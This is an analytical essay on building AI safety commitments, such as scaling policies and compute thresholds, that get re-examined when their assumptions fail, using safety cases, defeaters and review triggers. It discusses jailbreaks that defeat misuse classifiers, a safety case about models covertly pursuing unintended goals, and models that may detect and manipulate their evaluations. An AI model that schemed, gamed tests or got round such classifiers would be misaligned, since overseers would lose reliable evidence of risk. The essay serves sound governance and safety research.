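# Building AI safety commitments that are reexamined when their reasons erode

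## What a safety commitment rests on and how its reasons can fail

An AI safety commitment is a public statement by a company or a government of what it will or won't do to keep AI from causing serious harm. Courts and regulators enforce some commitments. Others depend on the company keeping its word. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a commitment of the second kind on November 30, 2026, when it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

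Commitments often outlast the circumstances in which people wrote them. Anthropic published its first general safety policy in September 2023, when language models were little more than chat programs. By February 2026, they could browse the web, write and run code, and carry out long tasks on their own, as Anthropic (2026) observed when announcing a new version of the policy. Anyone who drafts a commitment in this field has to guess how the technology will develop, what the evidence will look like and how other people will act.

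A commitment's rationale consists of the reasons its makers give for it and the factual assumptions those reasons depend on. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would mean that the commitment should change. Erosion is the failure of a load-bearing assumption, whether gradual or sudden. A commitment whose reasons have eroded may stay in force without serving any purpose, or stop protecting anyone even though everyone still complies. A company can also make the opposite mistake and drop a commitment as outdated when its reasons still hold.

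### Three kinds of commitment

A scaling policy is a developer's published framework linking its models' capabilities to safeguards and to decisions on training and release. It usually contains capability thresholds, levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models at that level, Anthropic maintains protections it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). They include classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and measures against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A promise to apply stated safeguards once a model reaches a stated capability is an if-then commitment,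 and the condition that activates the obligation is its trigger.

A compute threshold is the number of training operations above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. These operations are counted in FLOPs, each a single arithmetic step. Under the current text of the European Union's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*), regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

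Legislators can also tie a duty to a model's capability or a company's size. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, but most of its obligations fall only on developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Under the EU statute, the European Commission can place a model under the stricter rules based on its capabilities, without relying on the operation count.

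### The four links

Each of these commitments depends on four assumptions. The first is that the harm its drafters fear could happen. The second is that something measurable can stand in for that harm, because nobody can measure a catastrophe before it happens. The third is that a safeguard makes the harm less likely or less severe. The fourth is that other people, mainly rival developers and governments, will behave as the drafters expected.

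For biological weapons, the feared harm is that a person without specialist training uses a model to make one. Tests of the model's biological knowledge serve as a proxy for that danger. Classifiers are supposed to stop the model from helping, and security measures are supposed to stop a thief from running a copy without classifiers. Much also depends on the assumption about other people, which is easy to overlook. If a rival offers an equally capable model without classifiers, a would-be attacker can use that one, and Anthropic's precautions protect far fewer people than one would expect from its tests and classifiers alone.

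A compute threshold addresses a broader fear, that a very capable model may have dangerous abilities nobody has noticed yet. It uses training compute as a proxy for capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, describes the advantages of this measure. Every developer needs compute to train a model, and compute can be quantified. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an inspector can verify it afterwards. The threshold also spares universities and small firms, which cannot afford training runs of that size. The safeguards are evaluations and incident reports, which work only if someone acts on the findings.

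The EU statute gives part of this reasoning in a recital, an explanatory passage that accompanies the legal text. According to the recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's generality and capabilities, and regulators should adjust them as algorithms and hardware improve. The case for the threshold therefore depends on an explicit assumption that training compute predicts capability, and it would fail if that stopped being true.

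### How the links break

A measure can stop tracking the danger. Compute is the clearest case, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research estimating that better algorithms for language models are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. Many techniques applied after the main training run also raise capability as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase, at a small fraction of the cost. Developers can also improve a finished model's performance by letting it spend more computation on each answer, which doesn't change the training compute figure.

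Evidence can be ambiguous. An if-then commitment needs someone to be able to tell when its condition has been met, and Anthropic found this much harder than it had expected. Once its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the test results did not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. The company applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. Acting as a precaution settled what Anthropic should do, but gave it only a weak case for asking others to do the same.

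The same policy's threshold for automated research is a sharper example. One way to meet it is for AI's contribution to research to double the pace of AI progress. METR, an outside evaluator with access to unpublished data, concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it was plausible Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, 2026. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the company's private figures, yet most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that the models had not crossed the threshold. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), added that much of the evidence allowed several plausible readings. On November 10 Anthropic declared the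 threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The estimate of 1.97 is so close to the required 2 that a modest change of method can decide whether the threshold has been met.

A safeguard can prove unachievable. Some of the AI capabilities Anthropic foresaw would require protecting model weights against the most capable state intelligence services. The research organisation RAND calls this level of security SL5, and Anthropic quotes RAND's judgment that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. A promise to reach SL5 alone and on time depended on something no company could deliver.

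A safeguard can also become outdated because a better one appears. Anthropic has long paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to give answers its developer has tried to block. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on October 6, 2026, almost three months early, the company met its goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all those outsiders combined. The comparison was Anthropic's own and covered only classifiers for biological weapons. Even so, a rule that required testing by outside bounty hunters would by then have required a method that was no longer better than the alternative.

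Finally, rivals and governments may not act as the drafters assumed. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing one of its thresholds would help persuade other companies and governments to act. This hope came partly true for companies, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that governments had been slow to act and that officials had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. The company also argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so this part of the argument is a forecast about rivals and should be scrutinized as one.

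Some developers deal with that uncertainty through a competitor clause, which makes their safeguards depend on what rivals do. Under one such clause, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, provided it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Such a clause turns an unstated assumption about rivals into an explicit condition that somebody has to check.

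### Too strict and too lax

The reasons for a commitment can also erode because the danger turns out smaller than the drafters feared, which leaves the rule stricter than its reasons support. In its early policy, Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. It had picked that ability partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. In October 2024, the company concluded that the ability, at the level first described, did not justify ASL-3 protections, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further testing.

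Compute thresholds can become laxer over time even if nobody changes the text. If algorithms improve at the rate given above, their efficiency doubles four times in three years, and a capability that once took 10^25 operations then takes about a sixteenth of that, roughly 6 × 10^23. A developer could then build the kind of model the legislators meant to cover and stay well below the threshold.

This sort of rule can also become too strict, because training runs keep growing. In 2017, only two models had been trained with more than 10^23 operations; by the time *The Role of Compute Thresholds* was published, more than 200 had. A general rule at that level would now cover many models that have posed no extreme risk. A fixed threshold may therefore need to rise for one purpose and fall for another, so knowing that it is out of date is not enough to decide which way to move it.

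### Erosion and inconvenience

A rise in the cost of complying does not erode the reasons for a commitment. If classifiers become twice as expensive to run but still block the same dangerous requests, the reasons for using them still hold. Those reasons do erode if users find a reliable way around the classifiers, even if running them costs almost nothing. A company under commercial pressure will often learn of rising costs and failing reasons at the same time.

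One change to SB 53 came from outside the bill's rationale. An earlier version set the revenue threshold for large developers at $100 million. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, raising it to $500 million was one of several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The higher threshold may well be better, but opposition to a bill is not evidence about which developers are dangerous.

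Cases are harder when a safeguard is late. Suppose a company has promised to pause whenever its safeguards are not ready. The promise already covers lateness, so lateness cannot count as a failure of its reasons. Good evidence that the pause would not reduce the danger would count, for instance evidence that others would carry on regardless. In 2026, Anthropic made a similar argument when it gave up its own promise to pause unilaterally.

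Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of that revision, would give more weight to the burden safeguards place on companies. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that companies should seek the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". On this view, burdensome safeguards that achieve little divert safety staff from better work and create a backlash against safety measures in general. These harms are real, and a definition of erosion should not hide them. Drafters can account for them without letting every burden count as a reason to withdraw. If they think a safeguard is worth having only up to a certain burden, they can state that limit in the rationale at the start. Exceeding the limit then means that a stated assumption has failed, which outsiders can check. A limit that a company sets only once it faces the burden should not count in the same way.

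### Binding and revising

A commitment binds nobody if its maker can easily revise it, but making it impossible to revise may bind people to the wrong thing. Most practical questions about drafting commitments come from this conflict, which no wording can remove.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this as a promise the company could not go back on. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always been able to change the policy, and accepts that the company was responsible for the contrary impression. Anyone who relied on the stricter reading therefore had less assurance than they thought.

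The strictness also caused problems while it lasted. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to slow or stop its development unilaterally. Karnofsky reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. He is defending a change he championed, so his account warrants some caution. But the pressure he describes is plausible, because people have a stronger motive to avoid a finding when its consequences are heavier, and ambiguous evidence gives them room to do so. Few of his critics would disagree with his standard that "it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but there is a dispute over who decides which reasons are bad.

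Drafters have a few devices for avoiding both dangers. A review trigger is a date, event or measurement that starts a re-examination of the commitment itself, unlike a trigger that activates a duty under the commitment. A review clause requires a re-examination by a set time, but the rule stays in force meanwhile, even if nobody does the review. Under a sunset provision, the rule expires on a set date unless someone renews it.

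Who may act on a review matters as much as when it happens. EU legislators instructed the European Commission to amend the compute threshold when technological change makes that necessary. In California, by contrast, an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but legislators removed that power. Instead, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the state's Department of Technology must assess the law's definitions by January 1, 2027 and every year after that. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to make.

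## Writing down the reasons so that they can be checked

Anyone who reviews a commitment needs to know what its makers believed when they wrote it. Official reviews of US limits on computer exports found that the limits lacked a stated justification. By contrast, when Anthropic revised its policy in 2026, it published an assessment of which of its original hopes had come true.

A stated reason helps a reviewer only if some observation could contradict it. Almost nothing could contradict "Our classifiers reduce the risk of biological weapons," because it doesn't specify whose attempts the classifiers hinder or by how much. A drafter could instead write that a novice with less than $30,000 can't get useful answers to a fixed list of dangerous questions without months of work. If a hired tester with the same resources gets such answers in a week, the statement is false. *An Example Safety Case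 for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the source of this description of the novice.

### Assumption-based planning

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed a method for breaking a general justification into specific assumptions. They designed it for the US Army, whose planners had been extrapolating trends up to thirty years ahead. The planner starts from an existing plan and identifies its assumptions about the future (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993, *Assumption-Based Planning*).

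The first step is to list those assumptions. Some are stated in the plan. To find the others, planners look for places where the plan makes a real choice and ask what would have to be true for that choice to be right. They also question the drafters and read the speeches and studies that preceded the plan. When the RAND team did this for a draft of the Army's future doctrine, the team and the drafters agreed on 23 assumptions, eight of them implicit. Of the examples the team printed, only the implicit ones were arguably important enough that their failure would change the doctrine.

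Next, the planners pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside allies, but this assumption was not load-bearing, because its operations would have been the same if it fought alone. It also assumed that its long-range weapons would be effective, and the doctrine would have been in serious trouble if they were not. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could overturn it within the period the plan covers. To find such events, RAND asked military and policy experts to imagine waking from a thirty-year sleep with ten yes-or-no questions to ask about the world. Their questions showed what they thought could change, which included more than they would have predicted.

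The planners then attach signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption becoming more or less secure. A signpost should be unambiguous. If planners assume that the United States is the main guarantor of global stability, for instance, they have to decide what collection of cases would show that it no longer is, because one United Nations peacekeeping mission would not. A signpost should also be hard to fake, which is a problem for AI tests. Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate them, so a reassuring score is a weaker signpost than it seems.

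The last two steps prepare the organisation to act. A shaping action tries to keep an assumption true, and a hedging action prepares for its failure. In Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, a driver with an unreliable car and a dinner date can have the car repaired (shaping) or arrange to borrow a neighbour's (hedging). The oil company Shell did something similar when it considered building a gas platform in the North Atlantic. The platform's profits depended on high gas prices, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to buy no more than 35% of supplies from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners imagined a Soviet opening to the West and watched for the politicians and economists who might lead one, Mikhail Gorbachev among them. As a hedge, the company worked to cut the platform's cost.

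Some of these actions can wait. Dewar and colleagues ask whether a warning will come before the assumption fails, and early enough to act on. If no warning is likely, they ask whether the action would still work quickly after the failure. An action that fails these tests should be considered for the current plan. A developer that can update a classifier within days can wait for a new jailbreak. Securing model weights against a state intelligence service takes far longer, so a developer that waits for evidence of an attempted theft has probably waited too long.

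Dewar acknowledges that there is little hard evidence that the method prevents surprises. He offers cases in which it turned up an assumption nobody had noticed. In 2000, for example, a manufacturer's plans appeared to assume that the economic boom would continue. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so.

No planner will find every assumption, and the one that fails may be missing from the list. For example, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms contractors used to give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access. The setting that switched off blocking also switched off logging, so the conversations never went through the normal review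 process. In its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, Anthropic had not treated these platforms as a source of risk. When the company later searched the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its rating of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low".

An incomplete list is still useful if other people can add to it. Dewar suggests that planners admit the list contains only the load-bearing assumptions they could think of, because a fresh reader will often supply one that seems obvious. If the February report had stated explicitly that the classifiers covered all traffic, an engineer who worked on the contractor platforms might have corrected it.

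### Safety cases and defeaters

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Unlike a list of assumptions, it shows how the assumptions combine to support a conclusion. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and other industries later adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a case into objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope within which it holds. In practice, the writer starts with one broad claim, breaks it into narrower claims that would together make it true, and supports the narrowest ones with evidence.

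Google DeepMind published such a case in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model could do this only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed Gemini lacked at least one.

A defeater is a doubt that, if correct, would undermine a claim or the step from the evidence to the claim. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues went through the safety case's argument element by element and listed the defeaters they found. Against the claim that severe harm takes great stealth, they cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, although nobody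 was hiding anything. They also cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after deploying faulty code.

The CrowdStrike example is the better of the two. DeepMind's case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves, and Knight's loss was well below the billion dollars they chose as the financial threshold. Both events were also accidents. They show that ordinary controls can let a disastrous change through, but they provide little evidence about how often a deliberate saboteur would succeed. The review was useful because it showed that DeepMind would need to narrow its claim or find better support for it.

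The same review describes how a developer's own work can erode its safety case. Situational awareness makes an AI product more useful, so the developer will be working to create an ability that its safety case relies on the AI not having. The reviewers therefore want a safety case to state how long it is valid and why, and what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

A company can also write its safety case after deciding to release the model. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues think work on frontier AI encourages this by concentrating on deployment, whereas a proper case would start with the first design decisions and continue until the system is retired. Another paper by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), adds that people under time pressure can now have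 AI write a coherent case that nobody involved understands. The paper proposes that whoever approves a release should have to show that they can explain the argument, challenge it and predict what follows from it. The researchers have devised tests for this but have not yet tried them on anyone.

Insincerity does less damage when a company gives specific reasons. Outsiders can test an assumption whatever the company's motive for stating it, and a company that leaves its rule unchanged after the assumption fails will have to explain why. A dishonest drafter can still pick assumptions that are unlikely to fail, so outsiders need to be able to add defeaters of their own. This takes work. The DeepMind review occupied six people for about a day a week over three months, which is a long time for a company that wants to release a model.

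### Dynamic safety cases

Signatories to the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work. One way to do this is with a dynamic safety case, which links particular claims to regularly measured indicators, so that a bad reading prompts a review of the claim that depends on it.

Clymer and colleagues give the most detailed example, for a developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. Hired testers try to get dangerous requests past the safeguards, and the developer records how long this takes. It then estimates the annual harm from misuse:

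R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. The integral is therefore the average chance that an attempt succeeds. The developer calculates R both for a world without the model and for a world with the model and its safeguards. The difference is the risk the model adds, which must stay below a set limit.

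In this calculation, safeguards work by using up attackers' time. Suppose that attackers give up after six months and would need four with an unprotected model. Safeguards that add three months will stop them. If somebody then publishes a jailbreak that cuts those three months to two weeks, the attackers can finish before they give up, and the estimated risk rises at once.

In the case, the developer also promises to keep the testers working after release, and to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within one month if the testers find that risk is heading for the limit. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that suddenly defeated every safeguard. Risk took three months to cross the limit. They call the one-month figure arbitrary and the simulation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they leave open what to do about attacks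 that take only days.

Evidence can also go out of date because the developer has changed the system, even if there has been no alarming result. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes that each piece of evidence carry an expiry date, a record of the exact system it came from and a list of what it depends on. When the developer changes one component, only the evidence that depends on it lapses. For instance, a new classifier would invalidate the old jailbreak tests but not what the developer had learned about attackers' intentions.

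No frontier developer appears to have published a case of this kind for a model in use and kept it up to date. Clymer and colleagues wrote about a hypothetical company. Srivastava's example is an invented customer-refund system, and he says that nobody has validated his proposals empirically. DeepMind's case concerned a real model, but its reviewers couldn't tell whether the case had affected the decision to deploy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has said of frontier AI that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases".

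Engineers have made more progress with narrower systems. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes an automotive system called SMIRK whose developers combined a safety case with a monitor that detects inputs unlike the training data. It also describes a programme that monitors medical imaging AI across several healthcare facilities. Unfamiliar inputs are much easier to define for a system with one task than for a general-purpose model.

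### One promise and five assumptions

Anthropic's promise on biological weapons shows how a drafter might apply this. Anthropic promises to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first version, along with bug bounties and exemptions for trusted users. The details may change if the protection is equal or better, and Anthropic warns that it can't guarantee success against attackers who keep adapting. The promise therefore allows stronger safeguards but states no condition for relaxing them.

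Some of the evidence behind such a promise is public. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, and WDBO (2026), a news outlet, reported that it describes attempts at research that could have led to biological weapons. AISI found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, match the cyber capabilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, which bears on whether attackers could simply switch to another model. The table lists five assumptions that a promise like Anthropic's depends on. The wording and the tests are illustrative and not Anthropic's.

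| Assumption | Evidence for it | Observation that would overturn it | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without classifiers, the model would significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. | Models pass quick tests of biological knowledge, and people have attempted dangerous research with them. Laboratory results were unclear. | Laboratory trials in which novices with the unguarded model do no better than novices without it. | Looser, for the tested model and weaker ones. |
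| Getting past the classifiers takes more effort than most attackers will spend. | Timed attempts by hired testers; results of bug bounties. | A jailbreak that novices can use, that works on most dangerous requests and that survives a month of repairs. | Stricter: add other barriers or restrict access. |
| The classifiers run on every route to the model, apart from approved exemptions. | Configuration checks and logs. At Anthropic the assumption was false for eleven months. | Any unapproved route on which the classifiers are off. | Stricter: close the route and redo earlier risk estimates. |
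| The developer can respond before an attacker finishes. | A simulation with made-up parameters, which gave three months. | Evidence that a novice using the model could finish sooner than the developer can respond. | Stricter: restrict access first and repair afterwards. |
| Attackers can't get an equally useful model without classifiers. | Open-weight models lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The lag in biology may differ. | A downloadable model that matches the guarded one on biological tests and has no effective safeguards. | Looser for abilities that are now freely available; unchanged for the rest. |

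The last column matters most when two failures look alike. A lasting jailbreak and a rival's release of an unguarded model both give a determined attacker a way around the classifiers. The jailbreak calls for more protection because the developer's own model still adds to the danger, while the rival's release weakens the case for guarding abilities that anyone can now obtain. A company that wrote only that "classifiers reduce risk" could cite either event as a reason to drop them.

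The fifth assumption may also be short-lived. If biology follows the pattern AISI found for cyber, the assumption will fail for any given model within about half a year of release, so a yearly review would come too late. Developers could also abuse it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes "marginal" safety claims that a system is at least as safe as some comparator. If every developer picks its least careful rival as the comparator, they can all relax their safeguards in turn while the total danger grows. A drafter who includes this assumption should specify the comparator and the test in advance.

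The signatories to a commitment may support the same rule for different reasons. One government might want classifiers because it fears terrorism, and another because it wants developers to be liable for what their models do. Requiring them to agree on a single rationale could prevent an agreement. Dewar and colleagues encountered a similar problem in the Army, where some assumptions were too sensitive to write down, including that a separate Army would still exist in fifteen years. They recommended reviewing even those assumptions from time to time, in private if necessary.

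Signatories can go further and agree on which observations will reopen the rule, while each records its own reasons for supporting it. The drawback is that they won't have agreed on how the rule should then change. If a trial showed that the model gives novices no help, the first government's reason would be gone but the second's would still hold. The signatories would then have to negotiate what to do, but they would all know whose reasons had failed.

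Publishing assumptions also shows opponents which ones to target. To limit how much this helps attackers, a developer can publish the assumption and the result that would overturn it, but keep the test questions and working jailbreaks secret. Outside reviewers can check the secret material. Anthropic withheld some passages of its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) because they could assist misuse or were commercially sensitive, but it showed them to METR and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers a later report, drew on five passages withheld from the public and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

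Under this arrangement, the company still decides what the public sees. Before publishing its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had one of its models review the draft. One criticism in the review was that the company had blacked out an entire incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment and could have been described in general terms. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report anyway.

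If a political opponent, such as a lobbyist, produces good evidence that an assumption behind the commitment is false, and the commitment depends on that assumption, it ought to change, whatever the opponent's motives. The risk is that weak or selective evidence will arrive when the company wants to drop the commitment. Drafters can limit this risk by deciding what kind of study would count, and who will judge it, before anyone knows the result.

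## Choosing what sets off a re-examination

Once drafters have listed the assumptions behind a commitment, they need to decide when someone will check them again. The review trigger can be a calendar date, a defined event such as an incident or a rival's release, or a measured indicator that reaches a set value. These triggers catch different failures, and a developer that wants to avoid a review can evade each one in a different way.

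### Calendar dates

A review on a fixed date goes ahead even if nobody has noticed a problem, so it can catch gradual changes, and assumptions that no one thought to monitor. Anthropic's contractor platforms ran without classifiers for eleven months, and nothing dramatic drew attention to them. A scheduled check of every route to the model might have found the gap sooner.

If only a date triggers a review, a developer can release a model the week after one and have almost the whole interval before anyone re-examines the rules that cover it. The developer can also hold every review on time without doing any of them properly. Shorter intervals leave less room to time releases this way, but they make rushed reviews more likely.

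Anthropic ran into this problem when testing its models. Its original policy set a three-month interval between comprehensive assessments. In October 2024, the company changed the trigger to either six months' worth of improvements made after the main training run or a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. This explanation is plausible, although any company has a motive to test less often. The long laboratory trial on biological weapons that Anthropic later supported could hardly have fitted into a three-month cycle. These assessments examined models rather than the policy, but a policy review needs many of the same experts.

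### How much changes between reviews

A measure of capability that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) between reviews m months apart. The best-known such measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The table compares that rate with two slower ones.

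| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | In 6 months | In 12 months | In 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times | 10,000 times |
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 116 times |
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times | 16 times |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives METR's earlier estimate of seven months for the period since 2019. The yearly rate comes from *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, and applies to tasks that models complete without writing out any reasoning.

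A fixed interval between re-examinations can become too long if AI progress speeds up. When the time horizon was doubling every seven months, it grew by a factor of 1.8 in six months. At the latest rate, it grows that much in three months. Drafters who choose an interval are assuming a speed of progress, and they should write that assumption down with the others.

The time needed to act on a review also counts. If a company reviews its commitment once a year and takes six months to agree on changes and carry them out, a problem that appears just after a review can last 18 months. In that time, the time horizon would double five times, a 32-fold increase. To keep growth within a factor of g, the review interval and response time together must not exceed d × log₂ g, where d is the doubling time. At the latest rate, the limit is 3.6 months for a doubling and 7.2 months for a quadrupling.

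A four-year review is too slow for any commitment that depends on what models can do, because even at the seven-month rate, the horizon would grow more than a hundredfold in that time. A yearly review also looks too slow, unless something else can start one earlier.

The trend doesn't imply that models will be 10,000 times as dangerous in four years. METR put the longest time horizons of public models at about 27 hours in November 2026, and 10,000 times that is roughly 135 years of full-time work. Nobody has tested whether the trend continues that far. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But small errors compound, so a 10% change in the doubling time in either direction would give a four-year multiple of anywhere from about 4,500 to 29,000.

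Equal multiples of a time horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a human two minutes were nearly as hard for AIs as tasks that take thirty. Raising the horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size.

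Progress also varies by type of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that the acceleration might not extend to other tasks. METR's November tests included some that require judgment, and its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared estimates built on METR's measure with companies' data on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times the task length found inside OpenAI and 41 times that found inside Google. A constant gap would not affect the choice of interval, since only the growth rate enters the formula. But Naam also reports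 that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, and slower growth would justify longer intervals.

Drafters should therefore decide how often to review a commitment by how fast whatever it depends on is growing. A rule about finding software vulnerabilities may need a review every few months, while a rule that assumes models can't choose a good research direction could wait longer, as long as somebody is measuring that ability.

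### Defined events

A review triggered by an event can begin soon after circumstances change. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and supplements them when certain events occur. It promises an extra analysis whenever it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It promises another within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

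Comparing new models with those already analysed is a good choice, because if Anthropic compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, a series of small upgrades could add up to a large one without any step counting as significant. But the company decides what "significantly" means, and the 30 days start only once it has made its determination. A developer that wanted more time could delay that determination.

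Signatories to the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also agree to create, implement and update a framework for managing severe risks. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers must go through the Code's risk management process before releasing a new model with systemic risk in the EU or substantially updating an existing one. A model framework by METR (2025), which draws on the Code and the AI Act, has a section on updates that covers what triggers an assessment of the framework, what the assessment contains and how to log the changes.

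Releases are useful triggers because the review can finish before the public has the model. They are also easy to recognise, unlike "a significant change in risk". Substantial updates are harder to identify, and a developer could split one into several modest updates. A trigger tied only to releases would miss models that a company uses internally for months, and these may be its most capable.

In March 2025, Anthropic promised to reconsider all the capability thresholds in its safety policy whenever it upgraded to a new set of required safeguards. This replaced a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. The company had concluded that models do not gain dangerous capabilities in neat levels, so it made more sense to review all the thresholds together.

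An upgrade is a reasonable time for a re-examination, since the company has just studied its models closely. But Anthropic would upgrade its safeguards only if a model reached one of the existing thresholds or the company could no longer rule that out. If the thresholds were in the wrong place and a dangerous model fell below all of them, neither the upgrade nor the re-examination would happen, so a review trigger should not depend on the rule under review being right. The promise also relied on fixed sets of safeguards, which Anthropic stopped specifying for future capabilities when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

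Incidents and rivals' releases can set off a re-examination whatever the thresholds are. A developer cannot stop a rival from releasing a model, though it may be too quick to treat the release as a reason to relax its commitments. It has more control over incidents, which it may miss, classify as minor or keep to itself. Drafters can reduce that control by counting near misses and incidents at other companies, and by letting outsiders report both.

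No list of events will catch gradual change. Cheaper training, improving jailbreaks and growing reliance on AI inside a company may never produce a single event that anyone would notice.

### Measured indicators

An indicator can track a gradual change and trigger a review before any harm occurs. It can also directly measure the assumption behind a commitment. If a commitment assumes that attackers need months to get past the classifiers, the time hired testers take to do so is better evidence than the date or the number of new models.

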